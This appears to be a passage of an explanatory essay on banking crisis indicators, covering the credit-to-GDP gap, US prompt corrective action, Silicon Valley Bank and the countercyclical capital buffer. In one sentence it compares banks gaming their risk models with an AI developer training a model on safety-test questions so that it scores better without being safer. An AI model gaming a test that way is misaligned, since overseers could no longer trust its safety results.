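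*Early warning indicators of banking crises* also warns against confusing the two figures, and puts the chance of a crisis after a signal at around 50% in its own sample. Much of the difference between this and the example's 14% comes from the length of the window. Drehmann and colleagues found that crises came once in 20 to 25 years on average, so if the three years before each one all count as pre-crisis, they make up about 13% of the record. Replacing the example's 4% with 13% raises the chance of a crisis after a signal from 14% to 37%. A supervisor who hears that a signal means a 50% chance of a crisis therefore needs to ask over how many years. The article adds that its 50% estimate depends much more on the sample than its thresholds do.

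### Why the credit-to-GDP gap won

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wanted one indicator that every country could use as a starting point for setting the extra capital. It relied on a 2010 BIS study by Drehmann, Borio and three co-authors, which compared measures of the whole economy, measures of banks' results and measures of what it costs to borrow. The larger test in 2011 covered a similar list. These are the lowest noise-to-signal ratios that each variable achieved there while catching at least two-thirds of crises:

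| Variable | Noise-to-signal ratio | Crises in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 16% | 36 |
| Credit growth minus output growth | 23% | 39 |
| Property price growth | 30% | 25 |
| Credit growth | 33% | 45 |
| Share price growth | 34% | 28 |
| Premiums on banks' credit default swaps | 44% | 4 |
| Output growth | 60% | 40 |
| Bank losses | 71% | 28 |
| Bank profits | 79% | 28 |

Property and share prices rose well above their trends during the build-up to crises but fell back long before the crises started. A supervisor who followed these prices would have let banks run down their capital just before they needed it. The Committee thought falling prices could still help officials explain a release of capital once a crisis had begun.

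Bank profits gave a good warning in the United States and Britain before 2007 and in Spain in the early 1990s, but did poorly in other cases. In the United States in the early 1990s, total pre-tax profits rose throughout a period of stress, even as banks wrote off more bad loans. Losses were flawed as an indicator because they are low in every good year, however strong the boom, so a rule based on them would have required very high capital early in any expansion.

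Credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, were low before 2007 and rose quickly when the crisis began. But the Committee had data on more than one cycle only for the United States. There, a rule based on spreads would have called for a larger build-up of capital before the 2001 recession than before 2007, although the recession brought no banking crisis. The 2011 test covered only four crises for spreads and for the premiums on banks' credit default swaps, so their scores are weak evidence.

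Output growth failed as an indicator because recessions and banking crises follow different cycles. Recessions are more frequent, and Drehmann and colleagues found that inflation-adjusted credit kept growing in more than half of the recessions in their sample.

The credit-to-GDP gap rose early and steadily before the most serious crises. Dividing credit by output adjusts for the size of the economy, and subtracting the trend allows for the slow growth in borrowing that comes with financial development. The gap is also smoother than credit growth, so officials would not have to reverse their decisions every few quarters. The Committee had another reason to use the gap that did not depend on the scores. The extra capital is meant to protect banks from credit booms, and the gap measures credit directly.

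The gap performed worst when the danger came from abroad. In the year before the 2007 crisis, it averaged about 11 points below trend in Germany, whose banks lost money largely on loans to foreigners, and about 1 point above trend in Switzerland. It also stayed high after crises began, so it was no use for deciding when to release the capital. No economic or banking variable in the 2011 test signalled the start of as many as two-thirds of crises. The best, a fall in credit growth below 8%, signalled a little over 40%.

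### Later studies and the debt service ratio

The main alternative to the gap is the *debt service ratio*, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments. It can rise when interest rates go up even if nobody borrows more. Drehmann and Juselius tested it on 27 economies and 25 crises, computing a separate AUC for each quarter before a crisis so that a signal in any one of twelve quarters wouldn't count as a success. In their 2012 draft, both the ratio and the gap had AUCs close to 1. The ratio was extremely accurate in the last year before a crisis and less so further ahead, while the gap did well up to five years ahead. The published version, *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2014), keeps this ranking.

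Because the debt service ratio's best signals come so late, a supervisor would do better to use it as confirmation than as the first reason to act.

The 2018 BIS article extended the comparison to household debt and borrowing from abroad. The household debt service ratio had the lowest noise-to-signal ratio of any single indicator, about 20%, with a threshold 1.4 percentage points above its long-run average. It predicted around 70% of crises. Combining a debt indicator with house prices did better, with noise-to-signal ratios as low as 11.8%. Because house prices turn too soon, the combined signal required debt to be above its threshold now and house prices to have been far above trend at some point in the previous three years.

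Drehmann, Juselius and Quincy (2024), in *Aggregate debt servicing and the limit on private credit*, make a theoretical case for the debt service ratio. They argue that indicators such as the gap lack clear theoretical foundations and need statistical adjustments that can make them less accurate. The criticism is notable because Drehmann helped to establish the gap. Few people have produced this evidence. Drehmann also co-authored the study behind the Basel guidance, the 2011 test and all of Juselius's work on the debt service ratio, so agreement between these studies is weaker support than agreement among independent researchers would be.

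### Reasons to doubt a good score

These tests rely on few crises. At a threshold of 10, the gap caught about 24 of 36 crises. Even if the crises were independent, that result would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about a half to four-fifths. Reclassifying one or two crises would have put the success rate below the two-thirds that Drehmann and colleagues required. Crises are also not independent. The 2018 article compared all its indicators on 19 crises, and 12 of them belonged to the global crisis that began in 2007. An indicator that happened to be high in many countries that year would have scored well.

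The list of crises also involves judgement. Drehmann and colleagues started from two published lists and settled some dates by using their own judgement and writing to central banks.

The Basel Committee wanted a lower threshold that the gap would cross two to three years before a major crisis but not in normal times, and an upper one that it would cross before the worst crises. It chose 2 and 10 after looking at a table of the gap's values in the five years before past crises, so the thresholds were bound to fit those crises. The gap's designers had chosen its trend in the same way, trying several settings for how quickly the trend adapts and keeping the one that performed best. A faster setting, standard in studies of the business cycle, nearly doubled the gap's noise-to-signal ratio.

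The usual remedy is to set the threshold using one set of crises and test it on others. *On the Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Financial Crises* describes how earlier models often failed such tests, partly because their builders had fitted them to a particular episode, such as the Asian crisis of 1997. The 2018 article's results are somewhat reassuring, since its best thresholds were the same in a large sample and a small one, and the household debt service ratio had crossed its threshold before four of the six pre-2000 crises. But the samples overlap, and four out of six is weak evidence.

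A tester can easily use information that nobody had at the time. Drehmann and colleagues calculated the trend in the credit-to-GDP ratio for each quarter using only earlier data. This removes hindsight from the trend, but the credit and output figures may still include later revisions. In 2011, Edge and Meisenzahl found that revisions to US data changed the gap between the ratio and its trend only a little, but that adding later years to the trend calculation changed it substantially. They concluded that the gap was an unreliable guide.

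Drehmann and colleagues replied that no policymaker can have future data, and that it would hardly help anyway. When they recalculated the gap with full hindsight, its noise-to-signal ratio across all countries was 17%, slightly worse than the 16% without it. This is a good defence of using the gap as an alarm, but a less convincing one of using its size to decide how much capital to demand, because an error of several points changes that amount even when the alarm is right.

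A back-test is a reliable guide only if the link between the indicator and crises stays the same, and supervisors can change that link by acting on the indicator. If banks hold more capital whenever the gap is wide, some wide gaps will no longer lead to crises. A later tester who counts these as false alarms may conclude that the indicator has stopped working. According to the 2018 article, the tools that regulators had adopted since the crisis should have made banks more resilient, even where the usual signs of a boom remained. The article flagged Canada in mid-2017 on both the gap and the debt service ratio, but Canada had no banking crisis in the next three years. The scoring rule counts that as a false alarm, even if policy prevented a crisis. The article also cites evidence that similar indicators have worked since the 1870s, through many changes of regulation, which suggests that the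 link between credit booms and crises is not easily broken.

### The data a back-test needs

A tester needs consistently measured readings that span several crises, preferably in their originally published form. The readings must also cover many calm years, because crises alone cannot show how often an indicator gives false alarms. Someone who has not seen the indicator should decide when each crisis began and ended, and the tester should set some crises aside until the threshold is final. Developers of frontier AI models have no comparable record of disasters to test against.

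Testing a financial indicator against enough crises requires pooling data from many countries, which assumes that a given reading means the same in each. The Basel Committee looked for a link between a country's income and the size of its credit gap and found none, which supports pooling. But a gap of 10 percentage points is a fifth of the trend in a country where credit normally equals 50% of output, and a twentieth where it normally equals 200%. Lending in the first country can therefore grow proportionally much more before the gap reaches the common threshold.

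## Rules that act automatically when a number is crossed

A legislature can require supervisors to act when an indicator crosses a threshold. The United States did this for banks in 1991 through *prompt corrective action*, part of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act. The indicator is a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer lose anything. As capital falls past a series of thresholds, the supervisor must impose harsher measures, and at the last one it generally has to close the bank.

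### The delays that led to the rule

In the 1980s, supervisors left many insolvent American savings banks open. Closing a bank angers its customers and uses up insurance money at once, whereas a bank that stays open might recover. But government insurance gave depositors little reason to leave, so an insolvent bank could keep taking deposits and lending them out. Its owners had nothing left to lose from risky loans, because the insurer would cover the losses and they would keep the bank if the loans paid off. Waiting therefore tended to raise the insurer's final bill.

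The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed supervisors' work as the insurance fund neared insolvency. In April 1991, its report *Bank Supervision* concluded that regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of 72 cases. Banks with capital problems were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest measures, but this doesn't prove that the measures worked, because regulators chose which banks received them. GAO proposed a "tripwire system" that would tie forceful action to specific unsafe practices.

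Congress adopted a narrower version. Section 38 of the amended law set capital triggers, and section 39 required regulators to write standards for other matters, including management, pay, asset quality and earnings. Section 39 originally required the standards for asset quality and earnings to be numerical. In 1994, Congress dropped that requirement and gave regulators wide freedom over when to use the section, which left capital as the only compulsory trigger.

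### The categories and what they require

The current thresholds for nationally chartered banks are in eCFR's *Capital measures and capital categories*, from the online edition of US federal regulations:

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
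| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | | |

Common equity is mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. Tier 1 adds some other permanent funding, and total capital adds items such as long-term debt that is repaid only after other creditors. The ratios in the first three columns divide these three measures of capital by *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which safer assets count for less. The leverage ratio divides tier 1 capital by all assets, whatever their risk. A bank must pass every test to count as adequately capitalised, so a strong ratio cannot offset a weak one, as it could in an average.

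Under the U.S. Code, no bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised. A bank that becomes undercapitalised generally has 45 days to submit a plan to restore its capital, and the supervisor generally has 60 days to rule on it. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets. Until the supervisor accepts the plan, the bank may not grow, and it needs approval to open branches, buy companies or enter new lines of business.

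If the bank becomes significantly undercapitalised, or does not produce an acceptable plan, the supervisor must choose at least one measure from a longer list. It can order the bank to shrink or to replace its directors and executives. It must require a share sale or merger, restrict the bank's dealings with affiliated companies and cap the interest the bank pays on deposits, unless it finds that these measures would not help. Without the cap, a troubled bank could attract deposits by offering higher rates than its healthy rivals.

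The supervisor must appoint a conservator or a receiver within 90 days of a bank becoming critically undercapitalised. A receiver takes the bank over to sell it or wind it up. The supervisor can take another course only if it documents why that would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agrees. That decision lapses after another 90 days unless the supervisor makes it again. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average over the quarter that starts 270 days after it entered the category, the supervisor must appoint a receiver. But the law exempts a bank that meets several conditions, including positive net worth and sustainable earnings, if the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable.

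Supervisors keep some discretion at every stage, but the law requires them to justify delays in writing. They can also treat a bank as one category lower because of unsafe practices, but they cannot move it into the critical category for that reason.

### What happened after 2008

The system had its first serious test in the financial crisis. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed the 569 banks that fell into the bottom three categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed and 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks. Another 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and only 30 had recovered. A further 25 banks failed without entering any of the three categories.

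All 270 failures caused losses to the fund. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that had bypassed the process. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that the process had reduced losses by one to three percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. More than 300 banks had failed since 2007, at an estimated cost to the fund of almost $60 billion.

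If a bank closes soon after its capital falls to 2% of its assets, and its books are accurate, the insurer should lose very little. The median loss was more than a quarter of assets, which implies that many failed banks' books were badly out of date, although selling assets in a slump also added to the losses. Capital falls some time after trouble begins because loans go bad in stages. A property developer first runs short of money, then misses payments, and the bank may not record the full loss until much later. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less.

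GAO then tested whether other indicators would have given earlier warning. A rise of one standard deviation in nonperforming loans, those on which borrowers have fallen behind, increased a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8% to 7.8%. A similar rise in the concentration of lending in a few sectors increased it to 3.7%. GAO also combined several measures in a model. As of early 2008, the model's estimated risk of failure averaged about 20% for banks that later failed without triggering the process, compared with 3% for healthy banks. Most of the measures came from research in the 1990s, which reduces the danger of hindsight bias, but GAO devised the concentration index after the crisis. A 20% risk would not justify closing a bank, though it might justify requiring the bank to raise capital.

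Supervisors had often noticed the trouble. Among 252 failed banks, 82.5% had been on a regulator's watch or review list in their last two years, typically for 631 days before they failed. Yet of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action outside the automatic process until their last 180 days. For later failures, that share fell to about 22%.

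The FDIC objected that the study's timing had heavily influenced its results. The Federal Reserve said that troubled banks had struggled to recover mainly because they had limited access to capital, rather than because the system was ineffective. GAO replied that the system faces its most serious test when banks are in distress. A more serious limitation is that comparing losses among failed banks cannot show how many failures the rule prevented. FDIC officials said banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and a bank that survived for that reason would not appear in the comparison.

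### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which had $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, failed on 10 March 2023. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), its parent company had a common equity tier 1 ratio of 12% at the end of 2022, higher than the average for banks of similar size. Signature Bank failed two days later with a ratio of 10%. On 28 March, the FDIC estimated that SVB's failure would cost the insurance fund $20 billion and Signature's would cost it $2.5 billion.

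SVB had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. US rules let it leave most of those losses out of its regulatory capital as long as it did not sell the bonds. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, half of them bonds, and $8 of capital. If the bonds lose 12% of their value, it has lost $6 of its capital but can still report $8. If many depositors leave, it must sell the bonds and record the loss at once. Much of SVB's funding came from deposits above the insurance limit, whose owners had good reason to leave early.

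Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio was nearly twice the level for a well-capitalised bank, so no plausible increase in the capital thresholds would have triggered action. A trigger based on bad loans would probably have failed too, because the bank's problems were in its bonds and funding.

Leaving action to supervisors' discretion also failed. SVB had about three times as many open supervisory concerns as the average bank in its supervisory group. The Federal Reserve started an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and was still working on it when the bank collapsed eight months later. The Federal Reserve's own review (2023) blamed SVB's managers and directors first, but acknowledged that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". At Signature, liquidity recommendations from 2018 were still open in 2023, and the FDIC issued its only enforcement action the day before the bank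 failed.

### Proposals for earlier triggers

In GAO's 2011 survey, 23 of 29 experts wanted to modify prompt corrective action. They most favoured adjusting the capital thresholds for each bank's risks, raising all the thresholds, and adding a trigger that does not depend on capital. Of the 28 who answered a question about an asset-quality trigger, 26 thought such a trigger would help. Kupiec (2016), in *Fixing prompt corrective action*, similarly recommended using a ratio based on nonperforming assets as an early warning.

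SVB shows the difficulty of basing triggers on the previous crisis. FDIC officials objected on these grounds, telling GAO that the factors behind past crises might not matter in future ones. Regulators had also tried in the 1990s to include loan concentration in the capital rules but could not find a reliable enough measure. GAO's 2024 report nevertheless urged Congress to require triggers based on factors such as interest rate risk, concentration and poor management. GAO recorded that Congress had not acted by February 2026, and that the Federal Reserve was that August still reviewing its own procedures for stronger action.

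Another kind of trigger depends on how long a supervisor's concern has gone uncorrected. Since August 2023, FDIC examiners have had to consider enforcement when a bank has not corrected a serious concern by the end of an examination cycle. At Signature, this rule would have applied as early as 2019. Nobody has to predict which financial ratio will matter next, but the rule works only if examiners notice a problem and record it. They might hesitate to record problems if each entry started a compulsory process. When GAO reported, examiners only had to consider enforcement, although the FDIC planned to make the rule stricter.

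### The case for and against automatic rules

The best evidence for automatic rules is that supervisors who had information and legal powers still waited to act. Regulators told GAO that the law helps state officials close failing banks despite heavy pressure to keep them open. Its 90-day deadline also gives the FDIC and possible buyers time to inspect a bank, which the FDIC says leads to higher bids. Automatic rules also let banks know in advance what will happen to them, and help different agencies treat similar banks more consistently.

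Federal Reserve officials argued that examiners need discretion to adapt to each bank and to new risks. That is a good reason to let them act before a trigger is crossed, but a weaker reason to let them wait afterwards. A fixed rule can set the minimum response and leave supervisors free to do more.

Automatic rules also have problems that better indicators would not fix. In a slump, many banks approach the thresholds together and may all cut lending to protect their ratios, which deepens the slump. The countercyclical buffer addresses this by letting banks use some of their capital in bad times. The prospect of closure can also scare off the investors a weak bank needs. Governments may not apply the rules to the largest banks, some of which received emergency support in 2008.

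A threshold also treats nearly identical banks differently. A bank with total capital of 8.1% escapes the restrictions that apply at 7.9%, so banks have a reason to bunch just above the threshold. Raising capital to get there does no harm, but delaying the recognition of bad loans or making assets look safer defeats the rule.

### Gaming the risk weights

International rules agreed in 2004 gave banks a way to make their assets look safer. With a supervisor's approval, a bank could use its own models to estimate how likely borrowers were to default and how much it would lose if they did. Lower estimates reduced the risk weights and so raised the bank's capital ratio. A bank could favour data from calm years, or seek approval for models mainly where they gave lower weights than the standard ones. Supervisors found this hard to police because some low weights were correct, and banks knew their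 borrowers better than supervisors did.

Suppose a bank has $7 billion of capital and $100 billion of company loans. If the standard risk weight is 100%, its ratio is 7%, which counts as undercapitalised in the American table. If the bank's own model halves the weight, risk-weighted assets fall to $50 billion and the ratio doubles to 14%, although neither the loans nor the capital has changed.

In 2017, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision responded with an *output floor*. A bank's total risk-weighted assets may not be lower than 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. The bank in the example must therefore report at least $72.5 billion, and its ratio drops to about 9.7%. The floor lets banks keep using their own models but limits how much they can gain from optimistic ones. But it penalises a bank whose loans are as safe as its model estimates, and a bank can still manipulate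 its models to lower its reported risk until it reaches the floor.

The leverage ratio is another check because it ignores risk weights. Used alone, it would encourage banks to buy risky assets, since a government bond and a speculative loan require the same capital. American law requires both kinds of ratio, so a bank that exploits the weakness of one may still fail the other. The critical threshold is based on total assets, so a bank can delay crossing it by recognizing losses slowly but not by understating risk weights. Slow recognition matters more than understated risk weights for GAO's results, because mainly large banks use internal models and the median failed bank in the process had only $263 million of assets.

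### When an automatic trigger works

An automatic trigger works best when its indicator moves early enough for the required action to help. Capital is often a poor early warning, because by the time it falls the bank may be beyond rescue. It is a better trigger for closing a bank, since a bank that has really run out of capital should not keep taking insured deposits, whatever caused its losses. Even then, the books must be accurate and recent. A 45-day deadline for submitting a plan is too slow for a run that lasts a few days.

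The indicator should also be hard to improve without reducing the danger. A bank can improve its capital ratio by raising new capital, which makes it safer, or by changing the assumptions in its risk models, which does not. Similarly, an AI developer could improve a model's score on a safety test by training it on the test questions, without making the model safer.

The required action should match the strength of the evidence, so an uncertain signal can justify a limit on growth but not the closure of a bank. The body that must act also needs the means to do so. A supervisor ordered to close a bank cannot protect its depositors unless someone has the money to pay them, and the American deposit insurance fund was $20.8 billion in deficit at its lowest point after the 2008 financial crisis.

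## Bank capital buffers: a published formula and a discretionary decision

The *countercyclical capital buffer* is extra capital that every bank lending in a country must hold, whereas prompt corrective action applies to individual weak banks. The national authority raises the buffer when credit grows too fast and lowers it in a crisis, so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision designed the buffer in 2010 as part of Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis. A published formula gives a rate for the buffer, but the authority makes the decision and may set a different one.

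### How the buffer works

The buffer normally ranges from zero to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. At a rate of 1%, a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets must hold an extra €1 billion. A bank that falls short faces restrictions on dividends, share buybacks and discretionary staff bonuses, but not closure (Repullo and Saurina, 2011, *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III*).

The buffer is meant to stop banks from all cutting their lending at once to protect their capital ratios. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision therefore wants banks as a group to have enough capital to keep lending through a crisis, a more demanding aim than keeping each bank solvent. A higher buffer may also slow a boom by making credit more expensive, but the Committee treats that as a side benefit. Authorities announce increases up to 12 months ahead to give banks time to raise the capital, while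 cuts take effect at once.

Each bank's rate depends on where it lends. If 60% of a bank's lending is in a country with a 2% buffer and 40% is in a country with none, its own rate is 1.2%. When a bank lends abroad, its home regulator must apply at least the foreign country's rate, up to 2.5%, to those loans. Otherwise foreign banks could undercut local ones and keep the boom going.

### From the credit-to-GDP gap to a buffer rate

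The formula uses the credit-to-GDP gap, which the Committee chose because it had been the best warning sign of past crises. The authority first divides credit by yearly output. Credit here means all borrowing by households and non-financial firms, whoever the lender is, because a boom financed by lenders other than banks can still hurt banks. It excludes government debt, which tends to fall in good times and would weaken the signal.

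The authority then estimates the trend with the *Hodrick-Prescott filter*, a standard tool in economics. The filter picks the trend line that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (yₜ − gₜ)² + λ Σ [(gₜ − gₜ₋₁) − (gₜ₋₁ − gₜ₋₂)]²

Here *y* is the credit-to-GDP ratio in each quarter and *g* is the trend. The first part grows when the trend moves away from the actual ratio, and the second grows when the trend changes slope. The smoothing parameter λ (lambda) sets the balance between them. If λ is zero, the trend equals the ratio and the gap is always zero. If λ is extremely large, the trend becomes a straight line. Economists studying business cycles with quarterly data usually set λ at 1,600. The Committee uses 400,000 because credit cycles last longer than business cycles and the trend should not bend to follow them. The trend is *one-sided*, meaning that each quarter's calculation uses only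 data up to that quarter.

The gap is the ratio minus the trend, and it gives the buffer guide as follows:

- if the gap is 2 percentage points or less, the guide is 0%;
- if the gap is between 2 and 10, the guide is 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8;
- if the gap is 10 or more, the guide is 2.5%.

A gap of 6 is halfway between 2 and 10, so the guide is 2.5% × 4/8, or 1.25%. For the bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, that is €1.25 billion.

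The Committee published British figures to illustrate the calculation. Applying the formula to four of the quarters gives these rates:

| Quarter | Credit-to-GDP ratio | Trend | Gap | Buffer guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, third | 125.4% | 122.6% | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2006, first | 134.3% | 128.1% | 6.2 | 1.31% |
| 2007, first | 143.6% | 133.3% | 10.3 | 2.5% |
| 2009, first | 171.3% | 147.5% | 23.8 | 2.5% |

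The guide rose before the crisis, as the first three rows show, but the formula failed in early 2009 (last row). British banks badly needed to use their capital then, yet the guide was still at its maximum because borrowing had continued to grow while output shrank.

### What authorities must do and what they may decide

The Committee knew about this failure and told authorities not to apply the guide mechanically. Under this system of guided discretion, authorities must calculate the guide, publish it regularly and take it into account, but it "does not need to play a dominant role" in their decisions. They may set a higher or lower rate if they publicly explain why.

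The Committee wrote five principles to keep judgement from becoming arbitrary. It wants authorities to use the buffer to protect banks from the losses that follow a credit boom, and to leave managing the economy and house prices to other policies. Authorities may add any indicators they find useful, or build their own version of the gap, as long as they explain what information they used and how.

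Under the principle on misleading signals, an authority should not raise the buffer when the ratio has risen only because output fell. The trend is purely statistical and handles turning points badly, so officials should form their own view of how much credit the economy can sustain. The Committee advises them to check the gap against property prices, credit spreads, surveys of lending conditions, economic growth and borrowers' ability to repay. It warns that these can mislead too, since credit spreads may jump for reasons that have little to do with banks' health.

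When a crisis comes, the authority should release the buffer promptly and say how long it expects the release to last, because banks that fear a quick reversal may hoard the capital instead of using it. When the boom is confined to one kind of lending, the Committee also recommends considering other tools, such as limits on mortgage size relative to the value of the house.

EU law adopted the system but requires authorities to publish the guide every quarter, while the Committee thought one public comment a year would be enough in quiet times. The ESRB's 2014 recommendation also asks authorities to monitor signs of overvalued property, rapid credit growth, external imbalances, weak bank balance sheets, heavy private debt and underpriced risk. In countries whose banks it supervises, the ECB can raise a national rate it considers too low, but it cannot lower one.

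### Repullo and Saurina's criticism and the BIS reply

Repullo and Saurina argued that the British failure was part of a pattern. They compared the gap with economic growth in seven countries from 1986 to 2009. In every country except the United States, the gap tended to be high when growth was low, and the average correlation across the seven was −0.21. They explained that credit usually reacts late to a downturn, and the ratio then takes more time to return to its trend. A regulator who applied the formula mechanically would therefore tend to raise capital requirements in recessions and lower them in good times. Basel III's risk weights already have this defect, because loans look riskier in a slump, so banks need more capital for the same loans. Repullo and Saurina proposed adjusting minimum capital requirements in line with economic growth instead.

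The BIS published a reply in 2014, *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis tested the claim on 53 countries from 1980 to 2013 and found a correlation of only −0.08. They then dropped the quarters in which the gap was too low to call for a buffer, along with each crisis and the two years after it. The correlation rose to 0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

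Their main objection is that the buffer exists to protect banks from the financial cycle, the swings in credit and property prices that are longer and larger than the business cycle. They therefore judge the guide by how well it warns of banking crises, and give much less weight to its relation to economic growth. They concede that following the gap would sometimes have meant requiring more capital in the middle of a recession, and that such a decision could meet "stiff political resistance". However, they cite median estimates that a one-point rise in capital requirements reduces output by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

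The statistical part of the reply is weaker than it looks, because leaving out the crisis years assumes that officials would already have released the buffer. Repullo and Saurina are right that the formula alone would keep requirements high at the worst time, as the British figures show, but Drehmann and Tsatsaronis correctly answer that nobody proposed using it alone. They say the gap should inform decisions, not dictate them. The arrangement therefore depends on officials overriding the formula at the right moment. Output growth, Repullo and Saurina's alternative, was a poor warning of banking crises in the BIS's tests.

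The dispute also shows how much the gap depends on its inputs. Repullo and Saurina used a different credit series with a shorter history and put the British gap at 31.4 points in 2008, while the Committee's highest figure for that year was 19.3. Even with one data series, later figures can change the estimated gap. In a conference paper on the gap's reliability, Quast finds that the first reading and the revised one have different signs 37% of the time. A change of sign near zero would not affect the guide, which stays at zero until the gap passes 2 points, but Quast also finds that buffer decisions would have been wrong in both direction and size.

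### Whether European authorities follow the guide

The ESRB's *Summary Compliance Report* (2024) graded 30 national authorities and the ECB on how they had carried out its recommendation between 2017 and 2022, and found 28 fully compliant and three largely compliant. All but one calculated the standard gap every quarter, and most also used a second version adapted to their own economy. The grades cover whether an authority did the required calculating, publishing and explaining, so an authority can be fully compliant while setting a rate unrelated to the guide.

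Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, tested whether the guide influenced the rates, using the buffer decisions of the EU countries, Norway and Iceland from 2015 to 2023. Their main method, a regression with country fixed effects, compares each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries, such as a generally cautious regulator, do not distort the result. If authorities followed the guide exactly, the rate would rise by about one percentage point for each one-point rise in the guide. The estimated effect was −0.03, with a standard error of 0.08, which is strong evidence against an effect close to one.

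But the guide was zero in at least 75% of the quarters in the study, and the median gap was about 17 points below trend. Years of heavy borrowing before 2008 had pushed the trend up in many countries, and credit then fell behind it. The study can show that authorities did not follow the guide in a period when it was mostly zero, but it provides much weaker evidence of how they would respond to a boom in which the guide rose to 2.5%.

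Döme and Sigmund also tested the indicators in the ESRB's recommendation and concluded that authorities did not rely on those either. Their own results suggest that household loan growth is a partial exception. In three of their six models, an extra ten percentage points of household loan growth over two years went with a buffer rate 0.25 to 0.4 percentage points higher. They found no significant effect in the other three.

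Earlier studies agree that the gap had little influence on buffer decisions but differ on what did influence them. Herz and Keller (2023), in *How Do Regulators Set the Countercyclical Capital Buffer?*, call the gap's lack of influence a "CCyB puzzle", after the buffer's usual abbreviation. They find that decisions followed house prices and bad loans. According to Döme and Sigmund, the study included only countries that had already used the buffer, so it cannot explain why other countries never did. Edge and Liang (2022), in *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, find that credit growth made an increase in the buffer much more likely, while the gap had no significant effect. Countries were also more likely to raise the buffer if they had a strong financial stability committee, and more likely still if that committee or the finance ministry could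 set the rate directly. Most countries had not set up a strong committee.

Döme and Sigmund also found that buffers were up to about half a percentage point higher where banks did not help to pay for their own supervision. This could mean that banks influence the supervisors they fund, but only a few countries fund supervision without the banks, and those countries may differ in other ways. Buffer rates in those countries also tended to move in the opposite direction to the guide, so the finding does not support the idea that independent supervisors follow the formula more closely.

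### The 2020 releases and the positive neutral rate

The Covid-19 pandemic gave most authorities their first reason to release a buffer. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer (2020), in *The countercyclical capital buffer*, report that the number of countries with a positive rate had risen significantly in the years before the pandemic, and that many released their buffers during it. Döme and Sigmund say that in March 2020 almost every European authority with a buffer reduced it or cancelled planned increases. The authorities could not have relied on the credit-to-GDP gap for this decision, because the gap rises when output falls.

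National authorities acted quickly, but many had little or no buffer to release. Germany had decided in 2019 to set a rate of 0.25%, and cancelled it before banks had to hold the extra capital. The ESRB could grade only 11 of the 30 authorities on how they released a buffer. It judged ten fully compliant and marked one down for not saying clearly how long the lower rate would last. The other 19 gave acceptable reasons for taking no action.

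This experience increased support for a *positive neutral rate*, a buffer above zero that banks must hold even when credit growth is normal. The authority can still raise the buffer in a boom, and can release it after a shock unrelated to credit, such as a pandemic. The Czech Republic, Iceland, Norway and Sweden used this approach throughout the years that Döme and Sigmund studied. Lithuania, Denmark and Ireland adopted it before the pandemic, and Estonia and the Netherlands afterwards. The ESRB counted seven authorities that adopted neutral rates between 1% and 2% during its review period. In April 2023, *A positive neutral rate for the countercyclical capital buffer* (Behn, Pereira and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the approach's progress across the banking union, the group of countries under ECB supervision.

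Supporters argue that a buffer the authority releases is more useful than other spare capital. Banks hesitate to use up capital on their own, because supervisors and investors may see that as a sign of weakness. When the authority lowers the requirement for all banks, no single bank stands out. Döme and Sigmund report evidence that banks are more willing to keep lending after such a release, though they say researchers still need to weigh the policy's costs against its benefits.

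If a supervisor minds missed crises far more than false alarms, the best policy is to require extra capital permanently. A neutral rate comes close to this policy and also lets the authority release the capital when banks need it.

In Döme and Sigmund's results, the neutral rate explains more than any other factor. Buffers were about one percentage point higher in countries that had adopted one. Adding the neutral rate to the guide raised the share of variation explained to 44%, compared with about 5% for the model that used the gap and the credit ratio. Much of this is true by definition, because a country that has announced a positive rate for normal times will usually have a positive rate. The result still shows that the main decision was a policy choice, which the quarterly readings did little to change.

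### Two readings of the evidence

One reading is that discretion corrected a flawed guide. The credit gap was deeply negative in much of Europe for years, largely because of a boom that had ended, and it did not help in 2020. The ESRB noted the "diminishing prominence of the Basel credit gap" and growing awareness of its weaknesses. Authorities also did not use their discretion mainly to be lenient, since the average buffer across Döme and Sigmund's sample was 0.30%, while the average guide was 0.16%. If Herz and Keller are right that officials responded to house prices, those officials may even have used a better indicator. *Countercyclical capital regulation in a small open economy DSGE model*, which simulates an economy under different buffer rules, finds that the best simple rule responds to house prices and not to the credit gap. This result comes from one model of one type of economy,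 but it shows that departing from the guide can be sensible.

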